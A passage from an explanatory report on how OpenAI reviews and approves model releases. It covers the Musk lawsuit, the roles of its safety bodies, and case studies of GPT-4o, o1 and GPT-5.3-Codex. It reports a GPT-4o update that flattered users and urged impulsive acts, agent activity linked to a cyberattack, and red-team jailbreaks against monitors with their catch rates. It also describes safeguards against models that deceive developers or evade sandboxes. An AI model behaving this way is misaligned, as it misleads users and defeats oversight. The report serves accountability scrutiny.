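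Microsoft's lawyers focused more on money. Randall Jackson, cross-examining David Schizer, the governance expert hired by Musk's side, stressed that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job, but the exchange had little to do with whether anyone reviewed a model properly.

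On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide on Microsoft's role or on OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct disqualified him.

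The verdict had little to do with safety reviews. Under the time limits, Musk would lose if the harm he complained of came before August 2021, August 2022 or November 2021, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The launch of ChatGPT, the features episode and the complaint that first drew attention to the Indian test all came in the last months of 2022. Gonzalez Rogers had said before the trial that part of the case was about whether a jury would believe the witnesses, but the jurors could find against Musk without deciding whether Toner or Altman was telling the truth about events after the summer of 2022.

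The verdict therefore did not establish that OpenAI's safety reviews were sound, or that the testimony its critics cite was true. Musk said he would appeal, but the appeal that International Business Times described in July 2026 was xAI's, in a separate dispute over trade secrets. Even a successful appeal on the time limits would not settle the questions about the safety reviews unless it led to a new trial. The lawsuit is useful to outsiders mainly because former directors testified under oath and the court unsealed thousands of pages of documents.

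### How far to rely on the former directors

Toner witnessed the most important facts in the features episode first-hand. Altman gave the assurance to her and other directors, and she asked for the documents herself. McCauley witnessed the directors' doubts first-hand, but much of what she described had reached the board from others, including reports of a "toxic culture" in which people copied Altman's dishonesty. She also learned of the Indian test second-hand, although Microsoft has since confirmed it.

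Both women have a reason to defend a decision that failed and led to them losing their board seats. They had also been arguing for regulation of AI companies, and an account of a company misleading its own board supports that argument. Taylor and Summers had a comparable interest in defending the chief executive their board had endorsed. Altman had the most at stake, since Musk was asking the court to remove him. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about Toner's claims in 2024.

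Memories may also have faded, since Toner and McCauley gave their depositions in 2025, more than two years after the events of late 2022. People usually remember that they were misled better than they remember how many items were on a list, so Hagey's count of three deserves less confidence than the basic story. Toner seems aware of this problem. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that two published accounts of the firing were about right "in broad strokes", but that she did not want to vouch for every detail. She singled out "Karen's book", which is not Hagey's.

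However, the central complaint has not changed since November 2023, when the directors first said publicly that Altman had not been candid. Murati described a similar incident in her sworn testimony about the legal advice. She had brought the directors her doubts about Altman and, in Hagey's account, helped to document his conduct, so she was not independent of them. But she also signed the staff letter that threatened mass resignations unless he returned, so she was not simply on their side. Two people in different positions each reported checking something Altman had said about the DSB and finding it inaccurate. That makes it less likely that both statements were honest mistakes, but it doesn't prove that either was deliberately false.

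The documents Toner received would be better evidence than any further testimony. They should identify the features, and they may show whether the panel had rejected the unapproved ones or was still considering them. Hagey and Farrow describe the documents but don't quote them.

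## Who approves a model release at OpenAI today?

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release that Altman wants. OpenAI set up both bodies after his dismissal and return in November 2023.

Most of the process comes from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, found that the company had not published its planned rewrite by September 2026. The framework therefore predates the restructuring of October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (a company with a public mission in its charter) under the nonprofit's control. So that two state attorneys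 general would not block the restructuring, OpenAI agreed that the SSC would have powers that the framework does not mention.

### A "High" cyber model, step by step

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rates "High" for cybersecurity if it can break into a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish on its own, or if it can automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI worries that such a model would make attacks that now require scarce human skill easier and more common. It reserves the framework for "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

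Staff first test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best tools and settings they have, because a capable attacker would also try to get around refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The scores go into the Capabilities Report. The framework does not specify which team compiles the report, who appoints that team, or whether its members are separate from the people building the product.

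The report goes to the SAG. Altman or his designee appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and he can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so presumably a majority of members cannot overrule the chair. The SAG has already approved the threat model, which describes how such a model could lead to severe harm and is the basis for choosing the tests.

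The SAG can conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold if its scores stayed below the levels that staff set in advance. This model's scores did not stay below those levels, so the SAG would either place it at High or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious. It reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule out that they were.

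The SAG mostly advises, but it also decides whether the framework covers a launch when that is unclear. This decision is important because a launch outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report and no recommendation. OpenAI expects that a smaller or fine-tuned version of a model below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly.

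Staff then write the Safeguards Report. A model rated High for cyber capability needs strong security against theft. It also needs protection against misuse before customers can use it, and protection against the model itself causing harm before OpenAI's own employees use it on a large scale. For each safeguard, staff choose a measure and a pass mark. The evidence could include how often hired attackers succeeded with a given amount of resources, or how quickly OpenAI fixed a newly discovered way around the safeguard.

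OpenAI offers these as illustrations, not a checklist. It does not require the SAG to agree to the pass marks before the tests. Adding that requirement would be an easy way to improve the report, because reaching a pass mark proves very little if staff chose it after seeing the results.

Based on both reports, the SAG makes its recommendation, which may be for a narrower release than the one proposed. It can seek an outside expert's opinion but does not have to. It also considers what comparable models from other companies have already made possible. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledges this publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and finds that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

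The recommendation then goes to Altman or his designee, who may accept or reject it and who accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the SAG's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule sensibly prevents an advisory panel from blocking a launch by never finishing its advice, but its wording is broader than that. OpenAI sets no minimum time that the chief executive must wait, does not require the matter to be urgent, and has no special procedure for overriding the group. For urgent risks, there is a separate process in which the SAG speeds up its review.

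The SSC has "visibility into processes", and its members can review decisions and require reports from the company's leadership. But the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the whole board, and it does not specify that the committee's review must happen before the launch. Judging by this document alone, the High model could apparently go on sale once Altman agreed, though the directors could intervene.

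### What changed from the 2023 version

The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) published as a beta on 18 December 2023, already allowed the chief executive to make the release decision, even without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The changes since then affect what the directors learn and which models he may release.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
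| Papers for directors | Monthly reports and every SAG case, without having to ask | Visibility into the process, and reports on request |
| Final decision | Leadership, which the board may reverse | Leadership, which the board may reverse |
| Highest level OpenAI may release | "Medium" risk after safeguards | High capability, with sufficient safeguards (Critical needs them during development too) |
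| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside tests where OpenAI considers them warranted and available |

The change to how directors get documents is the most troubling. A month after the dismissal, OpenAI promised that directors would receive the documents "without needing to proactively ask". Helen Toner had discovered the missing GPT-4 approvals only because she asked. The 2025 version, as written, again leaves it to directors to ask. In practice they may receive as much as before, because OpenAI separately promised in September 2024 to give the SSC and the board regular reports on its technical assessments.

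The change in what OpenAI may release is harder to judge. The old limit looks stricter, but it depended on a poor measurement. Staff were to repeat the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and the company could release the model if its risk had fallen to "medium". In the 2025 framework, OpenAI calls that approach "flawed". A model that refuses every question in a test may look harmless even though a patient attacker could get it to answer. Examining each safeguard separately is a better way to find such weaknesses. The old limit was also less strict than it looks, because OpenAI could count restricting access to trusted customers as reducing the risk.

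An outsider can see when a company has broken a fixed limit, but mostly cannot tell whether it has met a requirement for sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as adding "stronger requirements" on what sufficient means in practice. Those requirements give staff more to document, but the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) still judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

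### The framework written for regulators

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

In the new framework, the High cyber model would fall into the second of three tiers, which OpenAI defines in nearly the same words as High. But the harms that count are smaller, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must add enough protection before deploying the model. The SAG and outside experts contribute recommendations to OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether that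 phrase applies to the SAG or only to the experts.

The new document refers readers to the old one's decision-making appendix for who approves a release. It adds one body, OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is legally the provider of the company's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI does not say whether these directors could hold back a European launch that Altman and the SSC had allowed.

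Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one, the Preparedness Framework. It objects that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, while the stronger promises remain in the old one. The Preparedness Framework makes the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and it requires development to stop at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework contains neither rule. The criticism is fair, but because the new framework refers to the old appendix, the state could argue that OpenAI must at least follow the decision-making procedure, and a court might have to settle the question.

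The two frameworks also give the SSC little control over the rules themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would approve an integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launches. But under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides on them. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal staff manage revisions and present the important ones to the SSC "for oversight". Neither framework requires the SSC to approve its text, though the committee may well have approved both.

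### How the Safety and Security Committee got its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he helped oversee decisions for which he was responsible. The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety and security processes. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" and did not list Altman among its members. Both the committee and the full board would have the authority to delay launches. The committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model.

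The nonprofit's directors gave the committee its authority in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish this resolution, which would show exactly what the committee may do.

The SSC gained a firmer footing from the restructuring a year later. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's, both supervise charities and could have opposed the plan. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the more detailed public wording on the SSC:

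- Oversight. The committee keeps the task of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, as they concern the development and deployment of models.
- Approval. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does in this area, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring.
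- Halting a release. The committee may "require mitigation measures", and these can go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release".
- Information. The chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety and security.
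- Motive. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching power to halt releases and calls the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". It does not mention a right to approve them, but it is only a press release about a longer legal statement.

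OpenAI's agreement with California is much harder to change than a company policy. OpenAI must notify the state before any material change to the committee's authority, neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes. The agreement also leaves both parties free to pursue other litigation. Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack a year after his office signed the agreement, and ITPro reported that he counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

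OpenAI had to give the attorney general the contract that creates the approval right, but did not have to publish it. According to Not For Private Gain, the company has disclosed nothing about this right, including whether it is still in force.

### Who sits on the committee

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) since September 2024. The other members announced then were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

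Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but may only observe the company's. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every other director of the nonprofit was also a director of the company. That would include D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman if they were still serving, and they would then oversee the company as members of the SSC while helping to run it as members of its board. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is meant to address this conflict. It probably does so as well as a rule can, but directors who have approved a commercial strategy may struggle to disregard it when a safety problem threatens it.

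The attorneys general wanted at least one director besides Kolter to sit only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. The two directors OpenAI added that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who made it. According to descriptions OpenAI published in 2024, Kolter had been the only machine-learning researcher on the committee, so Christiano became the second member who could question a test's design as well as its result.

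In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these numbers were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

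Christiano's statement does not mention a seat on the company's board. If he has none, he would count toward the two nonprofit-only directors that the Delaware commitment requires. The California text refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". If "current" means a director who was serving when OpenAI signed in October 2025, a newcomer would not count. The more natural reading is that the clause is meant to put another independent person on the board, and Christiano would serve that purpose.

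The members have other jobs, and it's unclear who helps them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight of the company. It also quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testifying that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit could probably get help if it wanted to. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the company must provide reasonable staff and services for free, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. With even two or three full-time analysts, the committee could read the test results behind a Capabilities Report instead of having to rely largely on the company's briefings.

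### Does the committee have the final say?

An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (September 2026), states that the SSC makes the final decision on releasing new models, including Astra. A user of the site reposted the article, and it cites no document for this claim, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the claim is close enough to the Californian agreement to be worth checking.

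Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could launch the High cyber model even if the SSC said nothing. The framework makes leadership responsible for "all final decisions", including the decision to deploy, and has the SSC oversee them. The SSC's power to halt a release under the Californian agreement is consistent with this arrangement, since the committee would have to act to stop a release.

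An approval right would ordinarily mean that OpenAI can't release a model until the committee agrees. However, the agreement gives the committee only an "effective" approval right, in line with practice before October 2025, which OpenAI had publicly described as briefings for the committee and authority to delay a launch. The agreement might therefore require a vote on every major release, or it might only restate the committee's power to halt one. It also limits the right to actions "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has not explained which releases it thinks those words cover.

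Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, suggests that the SSC looks at some models shortly before launch. He mentioned a "final review" when describing how the committee's requests for information had delayed models, and said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. The testimony does not show whether those launches would have gone ahead if the committee had not responded.

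OpenAI's most recent description, in a post of 18 November 2026, is looser still. OpenAI wrote that its determinations about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas the 2025 framework requires the SAG to review every covered deployment. The word "may" could mean that OpenAI has weakened this requirement. A more charitable reading is that the post covers research and internal use as well as public launches, and staff must make many determinations that never needed to go to the SAG. The post also requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, but it does not make clear who must conduct it.

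The documents support a narrower claim than the Chinese article's. The SSC can overrule the chief executive on safety, and nothing in the agreements lets him overrule the committee, so it has the final say on safety if it chooses to intervene. But there is no public proof that a release needs the committee's sign-off. The chief executive makes the decision that starts a launch, and the published rules let him do so without first hearing from the directors.

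Even the committee's final authority may depend on the rest of the board. The nonprofit's directors, who include Altman, created that authority by resolution and could presumably narrow it if they first notified California's attorney general.

### How much discretion the chief executive has

The 2025 framework does little to stop a chief executive who is determined to launch. If the advisers he appointed warn that the safeguards on the High cyber model are too weak, he can still judge the safeguards sufficient and accept the risk without breaking the framework. An outsider therefore could not prove a violation just by showing that he had ignored his advisers.

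There is a case for letting the chief executive decide on a release after hearing an advisory panel's advice. Someone has to be responsible for the decision, and he can pay for better safeguards, postpone a product and answer for the result, which the panel can't do. A panel might also speak less frankly if it could veto a launch. These reasons don't justify letting him decide without the panel's advice, or letting him alone choose its members.

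The main answer to this criticism is that the SSC can still stop Altman. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepted much of this answer when the deal was completed. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, partly because the nonprofit had kept approval rights over safety decisions and the power to halt a release. The committee can act even when a model is below OpenAI's thresholds, so its members need only conclude that the release requires more protection. They do not have to prove that Altman broke a rule.

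The California Attorney General's agreement requires the company's board and the members of the SSC to consider only the mission. Altman has this duty when he votes as a director. It is less clear that the duty applies when he approves a launch as chief executive, which the framework lets him do without a board vote.

The SSC also has to know about a problem before it can intervene. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The decision concerned testing, not a release, but the SSC's authority also covers model development. Staff made the decision well below the level at which directors would normally hear of it.

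OpenAI could close much of this gap for releases by restoring a small step from its 2023 framework. The SAG's chair was to send each case to the directors and the chief executive at the same time, so the directors would already have any warning the chief executive rejected. Under the 2025 framework, the SSC can require the same papers, but its members would first have to suspect that the papers existed.

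## How much time and evidence did OpenAI's reviewers have before releases?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies which reports the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives before a launch, but not how long the group has to read them. OpenAI has not disclosed this even for its best-documented reviews. The clearest sign that reviewers were short of time comes from GPT-4o in May 2024, when staff warned the SAG that it would have to work quickly. OpenAI has published far more about GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, but most of it describes the tests rather than how the reviewers interpreted the results.

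### GPT-4o: a week of tests before a fixed date

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework it had published five months earlier. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Three unnamed people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

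A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. She added that the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

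Testers can cover more in a week than one might expect if they prepare. The representative said his team had rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But rehearsals mainly help the people who run the tests. The SAG received a scorecard of the risks, and the team had warned it beforehand that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, which suggests that the company also thought the schedule was too tight.

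In April, the representative had also agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati and other leaders. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. This was a good idea because it let the reviewers reject the new version without cancelling the launch. But it would work only if somebody recognised the alarming result in time, and hurried reviewers tend to miss faulty tests and ambiguous scores.

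Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests but were dismayed that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. The Post did not report that the model was dangerous. William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned that February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark supports the claim of a pattern but isn't evidence about that launch.

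### o1: criteria and results, but no conclusion

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed the safety evaluation results and the criteria the company had used to decide whether o1 was fit to launch. Reviewing the criteria was useful because directors who see only the results have to accept the company's standard for passing.

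OpenAI did not disclose whether the directors saw the criteria before the results came in, how long they spent on the review, or whether they asked for any changes. It did not report a conclusion either, so readers have to infer from the launch that the committee either had no objections or was not willing to press them.

o1 is also a weaker example of independent review because OpenAI released the preview before it announced the committee's independence on 16 September. Sam Altman may therefore well have still been a member during the review.

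### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. The short deadlines applied to OpenAI's staff as well as to outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person who was involved in testing o3 before its release said that testing had been more thorough "when [the technology] was less important" (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*).

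One outside group, METR, has confirmed under its own name that it had about that much time. The nonprofit, which measures what AI models can do without human help, wrote that it received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before the release. OpenAI's own staff could have started sooner, so this doesn't show how long the company spent in total.

OpenAI mainly attributed the shorter testing periods to the automation that Johannes Heidecke had cited. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the current version of its framework, in which it argues that frequent releases need automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. When Obsolete, a publication that covers AI, asked about the shorter periods, a spokesperson referred it to the new framework.

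The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while many releases in 2025 resembled something OpenAI had already tested, and a computer can run an established test overnight. But automation doesn't speed up interpreting an odd result, and a deep dive may require laboratory studies in biology, which can't be finished in a few days. If the launch is next week, a SAG member who requests a deep dive is in effect requesting a postponement, so short windows make the reviewers' most useful request harder to make.

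Another dispute concerned which version of a model the testers had. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and includes a warning that the performance of the version in use may differ. The difference may well have been trivial, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account.

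The Decoder also found that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini includes a result showing GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow subject, but no such result for newer models. Someone who wanted to misuse a newer model might well fine-tune it if they could, and the GPT-4o result would be a poor guide to what that model could then do.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that the SAG had been working under a new leader, Sandhini Agarwal, for two months, and that she was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which protections were necessary. A former employee told the same publication that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". This one account suggests that staff outside the process were poorly placed to notice a broken promise, though it is weak evidence that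 OpenAI broke one.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what went wrong and is the fullest public account of a launch decision that OpenAI regards as a mistake. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

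The fault began in training. OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the added score, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

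The company then put the model through its usual review:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for deception and for invented facts existed, but OpenAI used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
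- In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned that its tone and style had changed, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

None of the staff testers explicitly reported sycophancy, though colleagues had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet built their work into its launch tests. The people deciding had encouraging numbers but also knew that a few colleagues were uneasy. They launched because users had responded well, and OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call".

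OpenAI's measurements were less reliable than it implies when it describes the decision as a choice between measurements and intuition. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, whether its answers are useful or just flattering. The staff testers' unease was the only evidence without this weakness, and the decision-makers gave it too little weight.

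After the launch, OpenAI watched early use for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it now concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and invented facts as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

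The account mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC and attributes the decision only to "we." It doesn't state who had the final say, how many testers objected, or whether that person received the objections in the testers' own words or as a line in a summary.

The SAG was probably not involved. The framework covers severe harm, and an incremental update falls under it only if the model's capabilities grow unexpectedly, so a change of personality counts as minor however many people it affects. Someone may instead have asked the group whether the update needed review, and it said no. Either way, OpenAI's most formal safety procedure did not protect against a fault that millions of people could have encountered within a day. The company relied on its process for reviewing behaviour, which it conceded had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the dangers it already tracked.

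### GPT-5.3-Codex: a well-tested safeguard with known holes

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a much better view of the evidence than is available for GPT-4o or o1.

Most of the evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's tests, which covered hacking puzzles, finding flaws in web applications, and attacking simulated networks. It completed 12 of 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in a harder multi-stage test run by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, and OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked the active defences of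 a well-protected target. OpenAI cautiously treated the model as High because it could not rule out that it was.

The evidence on safeguards was more troubling. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added an automated monitor, the Safety Reasoner, to catch dangerous exchanges. Testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a safeguard across many requests, and for individual dangerous exchanges that the monitor missed.

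| Who tested the safeguards | Time spent | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red-teamers, seeking universal jailbreaks | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial, from 21 submissions |
| OpenAI's red-teamers, seeking missed content | 2,151 hours | 132 misses, from 279 reports |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | About 10 hours | A universal jailbreak that, with up to 200 tries, worked on about 78% of test requests |

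The SAG found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI has argued publicly that jailbreaks are hard to discover, that account monitoring may still catch people who find one, and that the company can fix known weaknesses quickly. It decided that the six complete jailbreaks were "not blocking and will be remediated".

The claim that jailbreaks are hard to discover fits the red-teamers' results fairly well, since they spent roughly 230 hours on each complete jailbreak, but it fits the British result poorly. OpenAI itself observed that more skilled groups succeeded faster, and the High threshold mainly concerns skilled attackers. OpenAI's argument therefore depends mostly on catching attackers afterwards. It may be sound, since a user who sends the same dangerous request 200 times should be easy to spot. But in OpenAI's test on difficult examples, the monitor caught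 about 78% of the dangerous prompts and 89% of the dangerous responses. Most of what it flagged was harmless, and OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker.

Outsiders can't tell how the SAG weighed these results. It had a fuller Safeguards Report, but OpenAI published only a summary, without details useful to attackers. The red-teamers had worked with the earlier GPT-5.2 models, from December 2025 to January 2026, and the monitor's settings and the policy behind it changed during or after their tests. OpenAI thought the new model was unlikely to change the results significantly. The system card does not give the time the SAG had between the end of these tests and the launch in early February.

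### Did the framework require more?

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law, SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to be truthful about it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" in its compliance.

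The dispute is about one table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the table's safeguards include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning protection against a model that deceives its developers or works against them while the company uses it. The entry contains no exception. Read on its own, it applied as soon as OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and used it widely inside the company, although the framework never defines "large-scale".

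OpenAI relied on the neighbouring column of the framework, which describes the danger as a model that gets around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only "recently realized" this.

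Another table gives OpenAI some support. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response when a model that is already High in any category also has long-range autonomy. That entry would be redundant for cyber models if High capability alone triggered the requirement. But it would still add a requirement for biology models, for which the main table lists no misalignment safeguards, so this evidence is not conclusive.

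The framework's appendix makes the Midas Project's stricter reading the more natural one. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, and says that tests of long-range autonomy could support it. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it evidently expected someone to argue that a model could not act alone, and it put that argument inside the safeguards assessment, where the SAG could question the evidence. OpenAI's reading instead makes the argument a reason to skip the assessment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

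Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have needed better protection or a convincing demonstration that the model lacked autonomy. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and admitted that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It also had no robust test for autonomy, and relied on rough substitutes and the judgement of internal experts, including the SAG.

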